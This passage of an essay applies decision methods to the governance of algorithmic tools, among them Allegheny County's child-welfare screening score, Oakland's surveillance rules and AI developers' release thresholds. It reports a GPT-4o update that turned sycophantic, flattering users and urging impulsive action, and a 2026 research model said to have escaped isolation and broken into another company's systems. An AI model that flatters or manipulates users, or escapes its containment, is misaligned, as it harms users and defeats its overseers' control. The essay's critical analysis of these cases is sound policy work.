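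The score's effect on decisions is less certain. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study their reactions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too heavily on a family's past and took no account of its circumstances, but they did not object to such tools on principle.

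The county replaced the first version in late 2018 and stopped predicting whether someone would report the child again, because a high score on that prediction could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool remains in use, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and the county advises other places that are considering a similar tool.

### The objection about poverty

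These figures would not satisfy some critics. The tool draws on county records that include jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The treatment records don't cover parents who pay for private treatment. Critics argue that the tool therefore treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the county's consultation had no place for this objection. They studied 22 documents about public algorithms in three places, including eight documents about Allegheny. According to those documents, the county consulted its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whom the tool might score do not appear as participants. At the community meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it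 used only data the county already had. The evaluations then measured accuracy and racial gaps. The question of whether poverty should count as risk does not appear anywhere in the official record.

Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". An agency records only comments that fit the categories in its forms and reports, which leaves out the objections that would most limit its power. In their view, this happens even when officials are sincere.

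Their method shows what the county wrote down, which may not be everything people said. Parents could have raised the objection at an open meeting without anyone recording it. The omission would still matter, because officials who rely on the record cannot answer an objection missing from it.

The record also contains slightly more about poverty than the critics suggest. Dare and Gambrill mention it as a possible innocent explanation for racial disparities. If Black families are poorer, they write, higher scores may reflect a greater need for protection. But this assumes that a poor family's higher score is a good reason to investigate that family, which the critics dispute.

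The county's 2024 review summarises a study in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others discussed such tools. They said the tools widen surveillance, the money would do more good if it went to families, and affected families should have more say. The county concluded that their concerns "did not appear justified", and noted that nobody had shown them the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is a good reply to the charge that the tool increases racial bias, but it has no bearing on whether families would benefit more from the money.

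The county has a better reply on poverty itself. Children with the highest score were about 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury (0.65 per cent against 0.03). High scores therefore seem to identify children in trouble, which they might not do if the tool merely predicted how officials treat poor families. A critic can accept this and still think that the county should respond with money or voluntary help instead of an investigation.

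### Could an objectives hierarchy have carried the objection?

If the county had built its hierarchy with affected families and included "no tool" among the options, the analysis could have covered much of the objection. The claim that the records exaggerate the danger in poor homes is empirical, so the table could include the number of needless investigations per 1,000 poor families. The fear and stigma of an investigation could have their own branch in the hierarchy. The suggestion about money belongs among the options, as a programme of grants for families.

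However, "no tool" would not have met the objection by itself. Before 2016, the county required screeners to look through the relevant records by hand, so poverty could already count against a family. Critics would have needed another option, in which screeners decide without records of publicly funded treatment. Screeners might then miss some children in danger, and people could discuss how many missed cases would be too many.

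The food charity's method could have helped with part of this. Parents and screeners might have compared pairs of reports, and a parent who thought drug treatment should not count could have given it no weight. But others could outvote that parent, and voters would have to choose one family in every pair for the county to investigate. The method would suit a narrower question, such as how many needless investigations are acceptable for each child found in danger. The answer could help the county set the score at which investigation becomes the default.

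Lee and colleagues did not test their method on people with polarised views. They suggest that a larger project might have to exclude socially unacceptable opinions. An organiser with that power could also exclude people who reject the system altogether.

Some objections can't be turned into a weight. Suppose a few claimants tell the benefits agency that no AI system should judge people who need help. The agency could add a criterion on which the present process scores 100 and every AI option scores 0. If it reduced the advocates' existing weights to make room, the present process would beat C with a review team once the new criterion had more than about 21 per cent of the weight.

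But a claimant who accepted a weight of 25 per cent would be agreeing that a good enough AI system should be chosen. An AI option that matched the best existing result on each of the other four criteria would score 75, against 67 for the present process. At a weight above about 31 per cent that option would lose, but a still better system would widen the ranges on those four criteria and reopen the question. Someone who would never accept an AI system therefore cannot honestly give any of these weights.

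A minimum standard that rules out AI represents this view more accurately. It also settles whether to deploy the AI, so the dispute shifts to who may impose the standard. Some people may refuse to take part because they fear the agency will report their attendance as consent. No method can include them, and the agency should record that they refused and why.

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of public participation to AI. The ladder rises from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. Allegheny's meetings were consultation. The food project was higher up because participants' answers went straight into the algorithm, but the charity's staff held nearly half the votes and kept the final decision.

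Objections can be recorded without affecting the decision. Detroit's city council heard organised opposition to police facial recognition at several hearings and still extended the contract in 2020. Oakland, California, gives objectors more leverage. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safe. The default is therefore not to deploy, and the city has to justify deployment.

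Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to yearly reports, an independent reviewing body, a burden of proof on the agency, and a power of refusal that existed before any consultation. That power, like the right to refuse a waste site, works only if the people who hold it can find out what they are being asked to accept. Oakland's commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents the commission had requested.

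## OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update and the use of release thresholds

AI developers set conditions for some of their own releases, as Oakland does for surveillance technology, but a company can change the conditions it sets for itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in most of its tests, although some of the company's expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

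### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

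Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The problem came partly from how OpenAI weighted different signals in training. The company scores a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

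### The evidence before release

OpenAI had two kinds of evidence in favour of the update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions on topics such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users given the new version also seemed to like it, based on a comparison of their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old one.

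The evidence against releasing the update came from staff experts who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

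The users' response was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the update and to help evaluate it. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a test, whether or not its answers are good for people.

### From compensation towards a veto

OpenAI promised to change its safety review so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch. These problems could block a launch even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression, and even if users liked the model. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mainly to track progress.

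This can be interpreted as a move from a compensatory rule towards a veto like those in ELECTRE. In April, users' enthusiasm made up for the testers' unease. Under the new rule, a sufficiently serious problem would stop a release however enthusiastic users were. But OpenAI did not describe its decision as a weighted sum or its promise as a veto. It also said it would weigh both kinds of evidence, and it did not say how serious a problem must be to block a launch.

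The new rule might not have stopped the April update, since a manager could reasonably have decided that "slightly off" was not serious. OpenAI's promise to add tests for sycophancy may matter more, because a criterion can't trigger a veto if nobody measures it.

### Who decides in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the stages in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

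| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their everyday work | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

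Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough. Moving from research to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI tightened these rules after a research model escaped its isolation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

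OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The company doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

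Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the model's risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, this requirement also applies during development.

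Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gave a forthcoming model, Astra, the company's first Critical rating for hacking abilities. Under that rating, Astra needed stronger safeguards but was not banned from release.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a different arrangement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models much more capable than earlier ones. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that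 other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

In some cases an outside reviewer must also examine the report. The reviewer can publish criticisms but cannot block a model, and may finish after the board and the trust have decided.

Neither company explains how it weighs benefits against risks in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the comparison. Anthropic promises to say whether and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, but its policy contains no weights or scales for comparing them. OpenAI's rule for "High" models mentions only risk, but someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is "sufficiently" small, and that would be hard to do without considering the model's benefits.

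### Finding a mixture that everyone accepts

If every stakeholder has a minimum standard, a deployer could look for something that meets all of them. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to do this when people will only say yes or no. The deployer proposes a lottery, which is a mixture of options with a fixed share for each, such as sending 90 per cent of requests to a powerful model and 10 per cent to a safer one. Stakeholder i accepts mixture x if

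Σⱼ xⱼ uᵢ(j) ≥ τᵢ

Here xⱼ is the share of option j, uᵢ(j) is stakeholder i's score for that option, and τᵢ is the lowest average score that stakeholder will accept. This threshold can be the score of a baseline, such as the system already in use. The deployer doesn't see the scores or the thresholds.

Suppose the benefits agency can't afford the review team and is considering B and C. If each group's bar is its score for the present process (56 for the advocates and 25 for the managers), both groups accept either option. But if the advocates want at least 70 and the managers at least 50, the advocates reject C and the managers reject B. A mixture can satisfy both:

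| Share of claims handled under B (the rest under C) | Advocates' score | Managers' score | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67 | 62.5 | Managers |
| 25% | 69.9 | 55.3 | Managers |
| 35% | 71.0 | 52.4 | Both |
| 50% | 72.75 | 48.1 | Advocates |
| 100% | 78.5 | 33.75 | Advocates |

Any share between about 26 and 43 per cent works. The agency can find the advocates' limit by repeatedly halving the range. They accept 50 per cent and reject 25, so the agency asks about 37.5 next. It can locate the limit to within one percentage point with seven questions.

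With more people, Choo and colleagues begin with a mixture that satisfies everyone whose limits they already know, and ask the others about it. When somebody objects, they use the halving method to learn that person's limits, and then propose a new mixture. They stop when everyone accepts or when the limits they have learned contradict each other. With n stakeholders and m options, the number of questions is at most proportional to

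n² + nm log(1/ε)

where ε is the smallest step by which scores and bars can differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithm comes from the halving, so ten times the precision adds only a few questions to each search.

In the worst case, this is no better than learning everyone's limits at the start, which takes about nm log(1/ε) questions. It saves questions when few people object. With 1,000 stakeholders, four options and steps of 0.01, learning everyone's limits would take roughly 28,000 questions, while a search that found only three objectors would take about 3,100 (both figures ignore constant factors).

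A second version picks people at random and gives more weight to those who object. With m options and n stakeholders, it has to learn the limits of only about m³ log n people on average. This helps when stakeholders vastly outnumber options, but m³ is already 1,000 with ten options. Any method that is always right must ask a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to n, since anyone left out might object.

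Sometimes no mixture of the options satisfies every stakeholder, as when one insists on at least 60 per cent of one option and another on at least 60 per cent of a rival. Proving this is useful because the deployer then knows to stop searching for a mixture and improve the options, as the agency did by adding a review team.

The method relies on people answering honestly. If the advocates pretend that their bar is 71.5, the agency has to send at least 39 per cent of claims to B. If they say it is 73, no mixture of B and C works.

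A bigger problem is that a mix of models can meet a limit on average while exceeding it for some people. Suppose a claimants' group will accept up to 100 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims. The agency could meet that limit by sending a sixth of claims to D and the rest to B, but the people whose claims went to D would face a rate of 200. Mixing may also do little to prevent misuse. If one attacker could cause a disaster with a dangerous model, sending that model only a tenth of requests would reduce the danger by less than nine-tenths, because the attacker could keep trying.

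### Are thresholds a good way to decide?

A threshold is clear and harder to argue down than a weight. Managers who want to release a model can nearly always argue that a worry deserves slightly less weight this time. If the model has failed a published test, they have to break or change the rule to release it, and other people may notice. Thresholds also spare people from assigning a weight to things they refuse to trade.

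However, someone who sets a threshold is still making a tradeoff, and may not realise which one. Suppose the benefits agency allows no more than 85 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims. Only B passes. C with a review team has 90 and fails, although it is 20 days faster than B and $6 million a year cheaper. The limit avoids 100 wrongful denials a year, but avoiding each one costs $60,000, and everybody waits longer. It would also rule out C with a review team, which both groups prefer to B.

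A threshold gives managers as much freedom as a weighted sum does if nobody can say what would count as failing it. For example, a critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it very unclear how much assurance the company's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

Companies can also change their thresholds under pressure from competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

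Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make such a case and its own protections fall short of theirs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has similar flexibility and may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might not make the world safer. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Intense competition therefore weakens a threshold that depends on competitors' behaviour. Requiring the board and the trust to approve decisions based on this argument is a sensible precaution, though both are part of the company's own governance.

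Thresholds sometimes change for better reasons. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Two others tried to define more precisely when AI is speeding up AI research, which had been difficult to define. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company able to rewrite its policy at any time is essentially asking to be trusted. Users of an AI model have no agreement with its developer comparable to the contract that a Wisconsin town can enforce against a landfill company, or to the town's right to take the company to arbitration.

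### When versions change within weeks

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. British Columbia's committees took years to produce a plan, so stakeholders could not negotiate every update that way. They could instead agree on which changes would reopen negotiations, such as wrongful denials rising above 98 per 10,000 claims.

An objectives hierarchy stays useful from one version to the next, because people mostly care about the same things after an update. But a new version can cause a kind of harm that nobody had listed, so the hierarchy needs a review after every incident. Swing weights can also be reused, as long as the ends of each scale stay fixed. The agency could then score a new version in minutes.

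Outranking can miss harm that builds up over a series of small updates. Suppose the agency adopts C with a review team, at 90 wrongful denials, and ignores differences of up to ten. Five updates then add eight wrongful denials each. Every version counts as no worse than the one before, but the rate is now 130, far above the point at which the advocates would prefer B. The agency should compare each version with the one that stakeholders originally approved. The search for an acceptable mixture has the same weakness if its baseline is whatever system is currently running.

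### When a release is only partly reversible

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo what people had done on the new version's advice. Harm builds up while a fault goes unnoticed as well as while it is being fixed.

The benefits agency handles about 1,900 claims a week. If a faulty update raised wrongful denials from 90 to 200 per 10,000, the agency would wrongly deny about 21 more people each week. If it learned of the fault only through appeals three months later, the total would be about 275. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery and complained almost at once, but someone wrongly refused benefits may assume the decision was correct.

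In an additive model, the agency can allow for this by estimating each option's harm up to the point when it would catch and correct a fault. Reversibility does not need a separate criterion, because it matters only as a way of limiting harm, and counting it again would give it too much weight. In outranking, the agency could reserve its vetoes for harm that it can't undo. Negotiators can use reversibility most directly, by agreeing on a trial with an end date and an error rate at which it must stop.

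These arrangements work only while the deployer controls the system. The critic of OpenAI's framework considers misuse of a model's hacking and biological abilities a relatively small danger when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can withdraw the model if people clearly misuse it, and small-scale misuse will probably come before large-scale misuse. But OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows that a model can cause harm outside the company before any release.

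### When people dispute the chance of severe harm

Experts can disagree greatly about rare disasters. Less than a month before Astra received its rating, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule that rating out. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

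Suppose C with a review team carries a small chance each year of a fault that wrongly denies 10,000 people, and that caseworkers would prevent such a fault under B. By the advocates' weights, the fault would lower C's score by 417 points, while C with a review team leads B by only 3.3. The advocates should switch to B if they think the yearly chance is above 0.8 per cent. Two advisers who agreed on every weight would therefore recommend different options if one put the chance at 0.1 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The agency can use swing weighting to identify this disagreement, but not to determine which adviser is right.

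A veto based on how bad a result would be, regardless of how likely it is, would rule out almost every option, because almost any system could conceivably fail disastrously. The agency would have to say how likely a disaster must be before the veto applies, and the same experts would still disagree about whether an option had exceeded that threshold.

An objectives hierarchy can at least separate the two questions, as the Department of Energy did when it treated faults and drilling as scenarios with their own probabilities. In a negotiation, people who disagree about how likely a risk is can sometimes use that disagreement to reach a deal. A supplier who is sure a defect is very unlikely should be willing to promise large payments if it happens. But this works only if money can repair the harm and the supplier can afford to pay, and the worst risks in the developers' policies meet neither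 condition.

### When the people harmed are not in the room

In its comparison before the April release, OpenAI asked people who used the new model whether they liked it. AI systems often affect people who never chose to use them, and this method could not capture their views. For example, it left out the perspective of someone whose partner or colleague had just acted on the chatbot's angry advice.

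An objectives hierarchy can include the interests of absent people, which the other methods cannot do unaided. Swing weighting still needs someone to say how much those interests matter, and a stand-in may get this wrong, just as the non-claimants misjudged claimants' views. A veto can protect absent people if somebody sets it for them and they can find out when it is breached.

Negotiation is the riskiest of the four because the parties can reach agreement by moving a harm onto someone else. The agency's managers and the claimants' advocates might agree to speed up decisions by borrowing caseworkers from the disability programme. Both groups would benefit, but disabled applicants, who had no part in the negotiation, would wait longer. Requiring unanimous agreement would not help them, since only the people the agency thought to include would have a veto.
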